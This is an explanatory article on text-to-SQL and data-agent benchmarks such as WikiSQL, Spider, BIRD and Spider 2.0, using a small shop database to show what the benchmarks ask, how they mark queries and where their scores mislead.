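# Benchmarks for text-to-SQL systems and data agents: what they test and what they leave out

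## What text-to-SQL systems and data agents do, and what a benchmark of them contains

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Businesses, hospitals and governments keep their records in such databases, and many people who want answers from them cannot write SQL. A data agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a data task in steps, querying databases and running code until it has an answer. Researchers compare both kinds of system on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. A benchmark score often supports conclusions only about the kinds of questions, data and marking that the benchmark uses, so it helps to understand these parts, which a database of eleven rows is enough to illustrate.

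### A shop with two tables

A relational database keeps its data in tables. PostgreSQL's *Concepts*, a page in the manual of a widely used database system, describes a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as numbers, dates or text. An imaginary shop has two tables. The first, `customers`, lists the people who buy from it:

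| customer_id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ana |
| 2 | Ben |
| 3 | Chloe |
| 4 | Dev |

The second, `orders`, has one row for each order between March and May 2026:

| order_id | customer_id | order_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2 March | 40 | paid |
| 102 | 2 | 9 March | 25 | paid |
| 103 | 3 | 20 March | 60 | refunded |
| 104 | 1 | 11 April | 30 | paid |
| 105 | 3 | 18 April | 20 | paid |
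| 106 | 4 | 5 May | 50 | paid |
| 107 | 1 | 22 May | 35 | paid |

Each table has a primary key, a column whose value identifies exactly one row. The primary key is `customer_id` in `customers` and `order_id` in `orders`. The `customer_id` column in `orders` is a foreign key, meaning that its values must match rows in another table. It links order 104 to Ana without repeating her name.

A schema is the description of a database's tables, their columns and types, and the links between them. PostgreSQL's *Glossary* gives this as the general meaning of the word, which is the one text-to-SQL research uses, and also lists a narrower one, a named compartment inside a database. A schema contains no rows. The shop's schema would show that `orders` has a text column `status`, but not that its two values are "paid" and "refunded", unless someone had added a comment listing them.

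### From a question to a result

Suppose the shop's owner types: "How much has each customer paid us, highest first?" Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, describe how a database professional would handle such a request. The professional works out what the question means, then finds the relevant tables, columns and stored values, and only then writes the SQL. Here the owner wants a sum of money per person, counting only money the shop kept. The names are in `customers`, the amounts are in `orders`, `customer_id` connects the two, and the condition corresponds to the word "paid" in `status`. That gives:

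```sql
SELECT customers.name, SUM(orders.amount) AS total_paid
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE orders.status = 'paid'
GROUP BY customers.customer_id, customers.name
ORDER BY total_paid DESC;
```

The `FROM` and `JOIN` lines put each customer's name beside each of their orders, which makes seven longer rows. `WHERE` drops order 103, the refund. `GROUP BY` sorts the six remaining rows into one pile per customer, and `SUM` adds up each pile. `ORDER BY` puts the largest total first; without it the rows could come back in any order, because SQL guarantees none. The result is itself a small table:

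| name | total_paid |
|---|---|
| Ana | 105 |
| Dev | 50 |
| Ben | 25 |
| Chloe | 20 |

Without the `WHERE` line, the query would still run, but it would count Chloe's refunded 60 and move her from last place with 20 to second place with 80. Nothing in the output would look wrong. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it a silent failure when a data agent finishes without an error message but its answer is wrong or incomplete.

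Loose wording causes the same problem. If the owner had asked how much each customer had "spent", both 20 and 80 would be defensible answers for Chloe. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Labor Day in 2023", which is 4 September in the United States and 1 May in China. Even a clear question can have many correct queries. For example, a query could total the paid orders first and attach the names afterwards, and the result would be identical.

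A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, now usually does the professional's work. Given a schema, a question and an instruction to write SQL, it continues the text with a query. In the simplest systems, the model writes one query, ordinary software runs it, and the process ends.

### What an agent adds

Suppose the model writes `WHERE orders.status = 'Paid'`. PostgreSQL by default treats "Paid" and "paid" as different values, so the query returns no rows. The schema doesn't show the right spelling, and a system with only one attempt can't correct the mistake. An agent can see the empty result, query the distinct values in `status`, find "paid" and "refunded", and then correct its query. It can also check that paid sales by month (65 in March, 50 in April and 85 in May) add up to 200, the same as the four customer totals combined.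 And it can pass the monthly figures to a Python program that draws a chart, which SQL alone does not do.

The model cannot do any of this by itself, because it only produces text, including requests to use tools. The software around it, called the harness, carries out those requests, returns the output to the model and records the final answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the Data Agent Benchmark, describes a simple harness that gave one model four tools, which list databases, run a query, run Python and return the answer.

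Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, object that the term "data agent" covers both chatbots that suggest a query and products sold as autonomous data scientists. They propose six levels, from L0 (people do everything) to L5 (no human involvement). The distinction between L1 and L2 is the useful one for reading benchmarks. An L1 system suggests a query that a person runs and checks, while an L2 system runs its tools itself and adjusts to the results. At L3 the agent designs the whole sequence of work and a person supervises, which Luo and colleagues think current research systems only partly achieve. Zhou and colleagues' definition of a data agent starts at about L2. It requires a system to interact with its data over several steps, where later steps can depend on earlier results, so it excludes systems that generate an answer in one shot.

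*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an agent's work is exploration. OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each, and about half of the 44 attempts succeeded. Each task required data from two separate databases. An attempt took 12.67 SQL queries on average. By the paper's hand labels, 3.44 of these explored tables, 3.56 explored particular columns, 4.28 tried part of the answer, and 1.26 tried the whole answer. When the model received hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.38 queries. Part of the exploration therefore makes up for knowledge that a person who worked with the database every day would already have.

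In a separate test on BIRD, one of the main text-to-SQL benchmarks, the same group found that allowing more attempts raised success rates by between 14% and 70%. The test used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and stronger models may gain less.

Ma and colleagues ran newer agents on 104 harder questions and found a similar number of database queries, about nine or ten per question. The agents differed more in their use of code. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 13.8 Python runs per question and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.3, because GPT-5.5 tended to inspect the schema, query the data and compute the answer in one large program. Exploratory calls made up 51% of GPT-5.5's tool use and 22% of Gemini's. The two models ran in different harnesses, so these differences can't be attributed to the models alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that any test of an agent evaluates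 the model and its harness together.

Exploring a database matters far more when it has many tables. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes a company data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users, where finding the right table can be one of the slowest parts of an analysis.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of these systems must specify six things: the question, the data, the tools the system may use, the form of its output, the answer key and the scoring rule. The table compares a text-to-SQL item for the shop with two agent benchmarks. The second, *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), places agents inside a simulated food-delivery company in New York.

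| Part | Shop item | Ma and colleagues | Tomitsuka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "How much has each customer paid us, highest first?" | One of 104 questions, with a description of the databases and hints | One of 210 requests, 159 words long on average, phrased as a manager might phrase them |
| Data | Two tables | 17 datasets, each split across at least two databases | One warehouse of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows |
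| Permitted tools | None | Database queries and Python, no internet | Database queries and Python with statistical and optimisation libraries, no internet |
| Expected output | One SQL query | An answer in free text | A filed action, such as a forecast, a budget or a list of accounts to ban |
| Answer key | A reference query | A stored answer | The simulator's hidden records |
| Marking rule | Same result as the reference query (execution accuracy) | A script written for that question | A score of up to 100 for each filing |

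Some of these choices affect scores in ways that leaderboard readers would not guess. Ma and colleagues cut off internet access because several of their datasets are public, and an agent could otherwise download the answers. Their marking scripts pass any response that contains the correct answer, even if it also contains incorrect information, so a reply that Chloe had paid "20, or 80 with the refund" would pass. Ma and colleagues accepted this because catching extra errors would need human reviewers or a second language model as judge, and they wanted the same response to get the same mark every time.

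The output a benchmark requires determines what it can detect. If that output is a query, the grader sees only its result. Tomitsuka and colleagues argue that when a benchmark compares query results, it is hard to tell whether a close number is the agent's answer or an intermediate step, whereas a filing commits the agent to a value. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript, which records everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

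A model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so Ma and colleagues ran each agent five times on every question. A careful benchmark also includes a worked solution to each task, to show that it can be solved from the data provided. Every task in Argo-Bench has a program that solves it using only the tables the agent can see.

### Four kinds of question

The question itself is the part that most limits what a score can mean. Analysts commonly sort questions about data into four kinds. He, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Analysis*, put them as what happened, why it happened, what will happen and what to do about it. Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Bain vs. Agent McKinsey*, use almost the same scheme for business questions. For the shop, with its records ending in May, the four might be:

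| Kind | Shop question | Can one SQL query answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How much did paid orders bring in during May? | Yes: 85 |
| Explanatory | Why did paid sales fall from March to April? | No, though queries supply evidence |
| Predictive | Will Ana place an order in June? | No |
| Prescriptive | Which customers should get a discount voucher in June? | No |

SQL can only partly answer why sales fell. Paid sales fell from 65 to 50 because the average order fell from 32.50 to 25, while the number of paid orders stayed at two a month. Ben may have stayed away in April because of a bad experience or a holiday, but neither table records the reason. Li and colleagues give the example of a toy shop whose revenue drops after a competitor opens nearby, an event that the shop's sales records would not contain. Ma and colleagues left questions such as "why are my sales going down?"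 out of their benchmark because such questions have no single stable answer to mark against.

The predictive question fails for a different reason. Ana's orders came 40 and then 41 days apart, and a query can compute those gaps. If the pattern held, her next order would fall on 1 or 2 July, just too late for June. But two gaps are thin evidence, and the correct answer does not exist in the database until June is over. Cheng and Luo (2026), in *RDL-Bench*, express the difference in two formulas. For a question about the present state of the data, the answer is

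*y* = Exec(*D*, *s*),

the output of running a correct query *s* on the database *D*. For a predictive question it is

*y* = *h*(*D*<sub>>*t*</sub>, *a*),

where *t* is the cutoff date, after which the system may see no records, *D*<sub>>*t*</sub> is the set of records dated after it, and *h* is a rule that computes the outcome from those records according to the task's definition *a*. For Ana, *h* would check whether an order of hers appears between 1 and 30 June. The system has to estimate *y* without the records that determine it. People who type questions rarely announce which kind they are asking, so Cheng and Luo also test whether a system can tell the two apart.

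A prescriptive question needs at least two predictions for each customer, one with the voucher and one without. If Ana would have ordered anyway, her voucher only costs the shop money. Tomitsuka and colleagues similarly note that a promotion many customers redeem can still lose money if most of them would have ordered without it.

Text-to-SQL is therefore mainly suited to descriptive questions, and even some of those need more than one query. Every question in the Data Agent Benchmark is about existing data, but answering it requires data from more than one database, and often facts from free text. He and colleagues accordingly say the older text-to-SQL datasets cover only part of descriptive analysis. Those datasets contain very few questions of the other three kinds. Li and colleagues found that questions requiring more advanced reasoning make up 0.26% of BIRD's development set.

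## The main question-to-query benchmarks and how high systems now score

Since 2017, researchers have built a series of text-to-SQL benchmarks, usually designing each new one to be harder where the previous one was too easy. The databases grew from single small tables to schemas with hundreds of columns, but the kind of question hardly changed. Someone asks about records that already exist, and the system writes a query that fetches the answer. When Tomitsuka and colleagues read the leaderboards on 24 September 2026, the top scores were 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow and 82.4% on BIRD.

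### WikiSQL

*Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) introduced WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 questions over 24,241 tables from Wikipedia. Earlier collections were far smaller; GeoQuery, a widely used set of geography questions, had 880.

To produce questions on this scale, Zhong and colleagues started with the queries. A program generated a random SQL query for a table and used a template to turn it into a clumsy question. A crowd worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk rephrased the question, and two other workers checked that its meaning had not changed.

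A system receives the question and the table's column names, and must return a query. One item has a table of players drafted into the Canadian Football League and the question "How many CFL teams are from York College?", whose answer is 2. Every query in WikiSQL picks one column, may apply a function such as a count, and may filter the rows. No query joins two tables, groups rows or sorts them. The shop's owner could ask how many orders ended in a refund, but not how much each customer has paid, because the names and the amounts are in different tables.

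The model that Zhong and colleagues released with the dataset reached 59.4% execution accuracy, against 35.9% for the best earlier system they tested.

### Spider

The benchmarks that did contain complicated queries each used a single database and paired each query with four to ten rewordings of a question. The same query could therefore appear in both the training and the test questions, and a model could score well by learning which stored query to pick. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built *Spider* to fix both this problem and WikiSQL's simplicity. Spider has 200 databases, none of which appears in both training and testing, and most of its queries need several tables or several clauses.

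Eleven computer science students at Yale spent about 1,000 hours writing and checking Spider's 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries. About 70 of its databases came from college courses, tutorials and textbooks. For another 40 or so, the students filled empty schemas with generated data, and they assembled the last 90 from WikiSQL's tables. The databases have 5.1 tables on average.

The students also avoided ambiguous questions. They would not ask for the "most popular" class at a university, because popularity could mean its rating or its enrolment. Yu and colleagues thought such questions needed a conversation with the user, which BIRD-Interact, a much later benchmark, allows. They also excluded questions that needed outside knowledge, even the knowledge that a lifespan is the year of death minus the year of birth, and wrote out abbreviated column names such as "stu_id" in full. At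 first, systems also received the values to filter on. In the shop example, a system would have received the word "paid" and only had to put it in the right place.

The best model at Spider's release scored 12.4% under a strict rule that compared the parts of each query instead of its result. By 2024, methods built on GPT-4 had reached 91.2% execution accuracy, which compares results. The gap between the two figures overstates the progress somewhat because they use different rules, but by then Spider could no longer distinguish between strong systems.

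### BIRD

In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) had already asked what Spider's rising scores meant. The top execution accuracy had gone from 53.5% to 85.3% in three years, but a Spider database held only about 2,000 rows and a WikiSQL table about 17. Real databases are larger and messier, so the team built BIRD, whose databases average 7.3 tables and 549,000 rows and keep the original faults in their values. One salary column, for example, stores amounts as text with "US$" and commas, which a query must remove before it can compute an average.

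BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases in 37 fields. About a third of the databases came from Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions, and nearly half from a Czech repository of multi-table data for machine learning research. The team built the rest from open tables. Eleven native English speakers wrote the questions, and a separate group of database engineers and students wrote the queries. Two members of that second group wrote a query for each question independently, and experts decided when their results differed. The team published 9,428 questions for training and 1,534 for development, and kept 1,789 hidden as a test. It assembled the 15 test databases so that models could not have seen them.

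For each question, a system receives the schema and usually a sentence or two of background knowledge, and it returns one query. The knowledge often explains how the database records information. For example, a Czech bank's database marks accounts with weekly statements as "POPLATEK TYDNE", which would be hard to guess from the English question. By the team's count, 70.1% of questions need an explanation of stored values.

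BIRD is also the first text-to-SQL benchmark with a human score, 92.96%, and most later reports of progress compare systems with it. The benchmark's query writers had each passed an entrance test with at least nine correct queries out of ten. They then worked through the first eight of ten batches of questions, which became the training and development sets, while experts corrected their mistakes. The human score comes from their first attempts at the last two batches, which they made without expert help but with the supplied knowledge. Without that knowledge they scored 72.37%, and GPT-4 lost about as much, falling from 54.89% to 34.88%.

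The same annotators wrote the answer key for those test questions in a second round, after discussing their errors with the experts. The figure therefore measures how often a practised query writer's first draft agrees with a corrected version. A newly hired analyst would probably do worse, and someone who had worked with one database for years might do better.

### Spider 2.0

By late 2024, criticism of existing benchmarks had shifted to their scale. In *Spider 2.0*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that these benchmarks used databases with few tables and columns, asked for simple queries, and mostly ignored dialects, the variants of SQL that different database systems use. They included only databases with more than 200 columns or a nested structure, in which one cell can hold a list or record. They collected long queries from tutorials, forums and real projects, and wrote questions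 to fit them. Because the original queries were on the public internet, annotators first rewrote them, changing details such as the filter values or answer format in 84.2% of cases and the meaning of the query in 42%.

The result was 632 tasks. Some need functions that the older benchmarks did not use, such as one that measures the distance between two points on a map. The table compares the main setting, Spider 2.0-Snow, with its predecessors. The last two columns give Lei and colleagues' counts for each benchmark's test questions.

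| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Databases | Tables per database | Columns per database | Words per reference query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 80,654 | 24,241 single tables | 1 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181 | 200 | 5.1 | 27.1 | 18.5 |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 95 | 7.3 | 54.2 | 30.9 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 2024 | 547 | 152 | about 86, mostly copies | 812.1 | 161.8 |

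Spider 2.0 comes in three settings, and a score means little unless the setting is named. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the website where its makers keep the leaderboard, describes them as follows:

| Setting | Tasks | Database systems | What the system receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 547 | Snowflake | Question, schema and documentation | A query or its result |
| Lite | 547 | BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite | Question, schema and documentation | A query or its result |
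| DBT | 68 | DuckDB | A project folder and a database | A transformed database |

Snow and Lite began as tests of one query per question. Since December 2024 XLANG Lab has recommended running them with an agent that explores the database and submits a result table, which makes them agent benchmarks in practice. DBT is named after dbt, a tool companies use to manage data transformations. A dbt project is a folder of SQL files that each build a table. The system has to read the folder, complete or repair the files, and leave the right tables in the database. For the shop, such a project might build a cleaned `orders` table first and a monthly sales table from that. XLANG Lab introduced the DBT setting in May 2025, when it dropped the original setting, in which an agent faced all 632 tasks.

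Methods that scored well on earlier benchmarks did much worse on Spider 2.0. DAIL-SQL, a method for prompting a language model to write SQL, scored 86.6% on Spider and 57.4% on BIRD with GPT-4o, but 2.2% on Snow. An agent that could run queries and look at the results reached 23.8% on Snow with OpenAI's o1-preview model. The same model solved 10 of the 78 dbt tasks in the original setting. The agent solved 10.34% of the tasks that had nested columns and 27.38% of those that did not. Lei and colleagues sorted 300 failures by cause and attributed 35.5% to faulty analysis, such as ranking by the wrong quantity or misusing a dialect's functions, and 27.6% to picking the wrong tables or columns.

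### LiveSQLBench

All of these benchmarks become less trustworthy with age, because later models may have trained on their questions. LiveSQLBench, which the BIRD team launched in 2025, is meant to reduce this risk by adding new databases and questions over time. Some of its tasks also require a statement that changes the database, which in the shop might mean marking an order as refunded. BIRD supplies a sentence or two with each question, but LiveSQLBench gives the system a knowledge base in which the definition of one business term can depend on another.

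### The scores in 2026

The early BIRD figures below come from the benchmark's leaderboard page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. The May 2026 figure is from XLANG Lab, and the September figures are from Tomitsuka and colleagues. All rows except the last show past scores.

| Date | Best on Spider 2.0-Snow | Best on BIRD's hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | 54.9% |
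| July 2024 | | 71.8% |
| November 2024 | 23.8% | |
| End of May 2026 | 90.3% | |
| 24 September 2026 | 96.7% | 82.4% |

Spider 2.0 has larger databases and longer queries than BIRD but now has the higher score, probably in part because developers have access to its answers. In December 2024 XLANG Lab released every Spider 2.0 question with its stored answer so that developers could test their own systems, and they can now adjust a system against the same 547 questions as often as they like. BIRD's test questions are still hidden, and a developer has to send a system to the organisers to get a score. The Spider 2.0 answers have also changed. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), which extends the Snow setting, the maintainers discovered that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results, and they have kept updating the marking since. XLANG Lab warns that scores can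 shift for this reason. Errors in BIRD's answer key may hold its scores down.

Most leaderboard entries pair a model with a harness, and the harness can matter more than the model. At the end of May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% on the Snow leaderboard with Lei and colleagues' Spider-Agent harness, 38.39% with one company's agent and 61.43% with another's. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 10.55% to 63.80%. The Spider-Agent figures greatly understated what these models could do. BIRD has a separate track for single trained models, which restricts elaborate preprocessing, retrieval and agent software. Google Cloud reported a then-record score of 76.13 on that track.

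*Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) gives a higher figure for BIRD, putting the leaderboard at 82% and two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in the mid-80s. But its chart plots these models on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, an expert-verified question set, so their scores and the leaderboard's 82.4% are probably not for the same questions.

Zhu and colleagues also trained their own model, ReViSQL-K2.6, which scored above the human annotators' 92.96% on the verified set. It writes 16 queries for each question, groups them by result and picks one from the largest group. This costs $0.56 per question, 12 to 15% of what the two frontier models cost (roughly four dollars). The result is strong, but the comparison with people is loose because the annotators earned their score on BIRD's own test, not the verified set. On BIRD's hidden test, the best leaderboard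 entry in September was still about ten points below the human score.

### What Spider 2.0-Snow is made of

A score of 96.7% on "enterprise" databases sounds as if a company could hand over its own data and expect similar results. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who built a rival benchmark and so have an interest in the answer, took the Snow setting apart to see what its 547 questions cover. The questions are spread thinly over 152 databases. The median database has two questions, and 54 databases, over a third, have only one. Most of the data is public:

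| Source of the database | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's public datasets on BigQuery | 341 | 62.3% |
| Other organisations' public datasets on BigQuery | 39 | 7.1% |
| SQLite files from Kaggle, textbooks and software vendors | 135 | 24.7% |
| Snowflake's data marketplace | 18 | 3.3% |
| Other public data | 14 | 2.6% |

A fifth of the questions use databases that are synthetic, deliberately obscured or made as teaching samples, such as an invented online shop that comes with a business analytics product. These databases are realistic in form, but unlike a private company's tables, many of them appear in tutorials and textbooks that a language model may well have been trained on.

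The databases also contain far fewer different tables than their totals suggest. Tomitsuka and colleagues counted 13,022 tables, of which only 2,599 have a distinct set of columns. The others repeat the same layout for different days, places or versions, such as a separate `orders` table for each day. One database has 4,989 daily tables with the same columns. With copies counted once, the median database has 11 different tables. By the benchmark's own lists, 69.3% of the questions need at most two of them, and none needs more than eight. Tomitsuka and colleagues note that these counts don't measure difficulty. A question about two tables can still require a very long query, and finding the right two among hundreds of columns can be hard. But the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can trace one sale through ten or more different tables whose figures must agree, which is a common task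 in a large company's accounts.

### Why every question is about the past

Because of how these benchmarks were made, their questions are almost certain to be descriptive. In WikiSQL and Spider 2.0, the query came first and people wrote a question to match it. Spider's students wrote the two together. Only BIRD's annotators started with the question, but a second group still had to answer it with one query over the stored data. BIRD's experts also checked that each query returned something, and if it didn't, they altered the question until it did. Spider 2.0's annotators likewise kept only queries with non-empty results. The shop's records end in May, so a question about June's orders would return no rows, and an annotator would have to change June to May.

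The questions that come out of this process are mostly lookups, counts and rankings. BIRD's include how many petrol stations in the Czech Republic belong to the premium segment, and the average height of Marvel superheroes. Li, Tao and colleagues, who built the CORGI benchmark to test other kinds of question, classed 0.26% of BIRD's development questions, or four out of 1,534, as needing advanced reasoning. The data would also support questions about prediction. Nearly half of BIRD's databases come from a Czech repository meant for machine learning research, where the usual task is to predict an unknown value from linked tables. BIRD's questions cover only what is already in those tables. LiveSQLBench's instructions to change a database don't require prediction either, since a checker can immediately compare the database with the intended state.

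Longer queries still summarise recorded rows, including those in Spider 2.0 that compute correlations, standard deviations and trends within groups. A query can even produce something that looks like a forecast. Suppose a benchmark item required the system to project the shop's June sales as the average of the previous three months. Paid sales in those months were 65, 50 and 85, so the reference query would return 66.67, and a system that returned 66.67 would be marked right whatever the shop sold in June.

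## How a predicted query is marked right or wrong

To mark a predicted query, a text-to-SQL benchmark compares it with the reference query. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, define what this comparison should ideally establish. A predicted query *q* is equivalent to a reference query *g* if

*q*(*D*) = *g*(*D*) for every possible database *D*,

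where *q*(*D*) is the result of running *q* on *D*. No program can decide this for every pair of queries, so benchmarks approximate it. They compare either the text of the two queries or their results on a limited number of databases. Such a rule can pass a wrong query, which is a false positive, or fail a right one, which is a false negative.

### Comparing the text of the queries

The earliest benchmarks required the predicted query to be the same string as the reference query. Spider's looser test, usually called exact match or exact set match, splits each query into its clauses (`SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY` and so on) and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of two conditions doesn't matter. A question scores 1 if all the clauses agree and 0 otherwise, and a system's score is the average.

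Exact match often fails queries that are right. Suppose the shop's owner asks for the date of the latest order. One query could ask for the maximum date:

```sql
SELECT MAX(order_date) FROM orders;
```

Another could sort the orders by date and keep the first row:

```sql
SELECT order_date FROM orders ORDER BY order_date DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Both queries return 22 May, but their clauses differ, so exact match marks one wrong if the other is the reference. Zhong, Yu and Klein examined 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard and found that exact match wrongly rejected 2.6% of queries on average, and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. On questions that Spider classes as hard, the highest rate for any system was 12.1%. Harder questions have more possible solutions, so exact match became less accurate as systems improved.

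Spider's version could also pass wrong queries because it ignored constants, so a query that added up refunded orders would match one that added up paid orders. A bug also made the script ignore the conditions that link two tables. Zhong, Yu and Klein ranked the 21 systems by the official script and by a more reliable method described below. The rank correlation was only 0.40, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fixing the bug raised it to 0.91.

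### Comparing results on one database

Execution accuracy ignores how a query is written. The benchmark runs both queries on its test database and compares the results:

EX = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*q*<sub>i</sub>(*D*<sub>i</sub>) = *g*<sub>i</sub>(*D*<sub>i</sub>)],

where *N* is the number of questions and the bracket counts as 1 if the two results for question *i* agree and 0 if they don't. Both queries for the latest order date now pass.

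The weakness is that two different queries can return the same result by coincidence. Suppose the question is "How many customers ordered in March?" The reference query counts each customer once:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

A system leaves out `DISTINCT` and counts orders instead:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders
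WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31';
```

The shop's March orders are 101, 102 and 103, from Ana, Ben and Chloe. Both queries return 3, so the wrong one is marked right. If Ana had also placed order 108 on 25 March, the wrong query would return 4 and the reference query would still return 3.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a BIRD question about male patients with Behçet's disease. One query for it counts examinations and another counts patients. Both happen to return 2 on BIRD's database, although a patient can have several examinations.

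Zhong, Yu and Klein estimated that checking results on a single database wrongly passed 6.5% of queries on Spider's development questions and 11.0% on the hardest group, where the rate for the worst system was 17.6%. Most of the systems kept their order under the better method, so in 2020 the single-database check ranked systems fairly well but overstated every system's score.

### Comparing results on many databases

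One remedy is to run the predicted and reference queries on more databases, chosen so that a wrong prediction is likely to return a different result. Zhong, Yu and Klein call such a collection a distilled test suite and build it in three steps.

1. They make small changes to the reference query, one at a time. A change might replace a number, a piece of text, a column or a comparison, or delete part of the query. They call the results neighbour queries. There were 94 per reference query on average, and for the March question one of them would be the query without `DISTINCT`.
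2. They fill the schema with random data that respects column types and foreign keys. They also mix in values from the reference query and near misses of them, since random text would almost never contain the word "paid".
3. They keep a random database only if it separates the reference query from some neighbour that no earlier database has separated. A database with two March orders from Ana would do this for the query without `DISTINCT`.

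A predicted query passes only if it gives the same result as the reference query on every database in the test suite. On Spider's original databases, about 5% of the neighbours (slightly altered versions of the reference queries) gave the same results as the reference queries. Using 1,000 random databases per schema reduced this to under 1%. Distillation then cut the suite to 695 databases for all 1,034 development questions. Running the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein also checked by hand 100 predicted queries that exact match had marked wrong and the suite had marked right, and all 100 were right.

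A suite is still a finite sample, and its databases are designed to catch small changes to the reference query, so it can miss other mistakes. Suppose the owner asks who has paid the most. The reference query returns every customer whose total equals the highest, while the system's query sorts the totals and keeps the first row. Both return Ana, with 105. If Dev's total were also 105, the reference query would return both names and the system's query only one. Random data rarely contains such a tie, because the numbers come from an enormous range. Queries with many conditions cause a different problem. They tend to return nothing on random data, so a wrong query that also returns nothing matches them. *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers* (2022) addresses this by first looking for a database on which the reference query returns something.

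Random data can also cause a correct query to be marked wrong, because it can include rows that would never occur in practice. Suppose the shop's `orders` table also had a `refund_date` column, filled in exactly when an order's status was "refunded". A query for refunded orders could then check either column. A random database might contain a paid order with a refund date, and the two queries would return different results. Zhong, Yu and Klein recommend that benchmark builders write down rules like the one linking these columns when they create the data.

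### Searching for a database that separates two queries

A program can also work out what a database must contain to expose errors in a query, instead of generating databases at random. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the query's plan, the sequence of steps that a database system would carry out. The shop query for total payments per customer filters the orders, joins them to customers and adds up each group. ParSEval lists the possible outcomes of each step. To cover them, the database needs at least one paid order and one unpaid order for the filter, a customer with a paid order and a customer without one for the join, and a customer with several paid orders for the grouping.

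ParSEval turns this list into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all of them. It starts with one row per table and adds rows if that fails. The filter always needs at least two rows, because a single order can't be both paid and unpaid. When the conditions get too complicated, ParSEval fills in some values itself, such as customer numbers, and leaves the rest to the solver. This shortcut raised the share of BIRD query pairs it could handle from 49% to 98%.

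Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,534 predicted queries for BIRD. They labeled the predictions by hand and judged 979 not equivalent to their reference queries. The table shows how many of the 979 each method detected.

| Method | How it works | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| ParSEval | Builds databases from the query's plan | 91.0% |
| Zhong, Yu and Klein's test suites | Selects from random databases | 76.3% |
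| VeriEQL | Searches for a small separating database by symbolic reasoning | 46.2% |
| SQLSolver | Tries to prove equivalence | 27.9% |

In this comparison, ParSEval and the random method could build data from both queries in a pair. A benchmark usually has to prepare its databases before it receives predictions, so Chen and colleagues also built a suite from the reference queries alone. On this suite, the two queries returned different results in 59.5% of the pairs, compared with 50.3% on BIRD's own databases, a difference of about nine points in the tested model's score. The suite took up 88 MB, compared with 1.7 GB for BIRD's databases.

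Some of the cases ParSEval missed involve empty cells. In SQL, `COUNT(amount)` skips an order with no amount, while `COUNT(*)` includes it. A second paper, also named *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), presents an interactive version that generates databases with empty cells and lets the user choose whether duplicate rows matter.

Klopfenstein and colleagues ran a similar search, limited to five rows per table, on the queries that ten leading systems had produced for BIRD. Scores fell by 10 to 14 points, and the top system dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and finished fourth. Finding a database on which two queries return different results proves that the queries differ, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. In many of the cases that Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected, the reference query was at fault.

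A stricter marking rule isn't necessarily more accurate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, asked two SQL experts to judge answers from two models on a 508-question version of Spider, without telling them how the answers had scored. Of the answers that had failed the test suite, the experts judged only 36.8% from one model and 36.3% from the other to be wrong. They also rejected 17.7% and 15.1% of the answers that had passed. Where the two experts agreed, checking on a single database and checking with the test suite each matched their judgment only 74% to 80% of the time. A larger suite measures equivalence with the reference query more precisely, but it can't correct for a vague question or a bad reference query.

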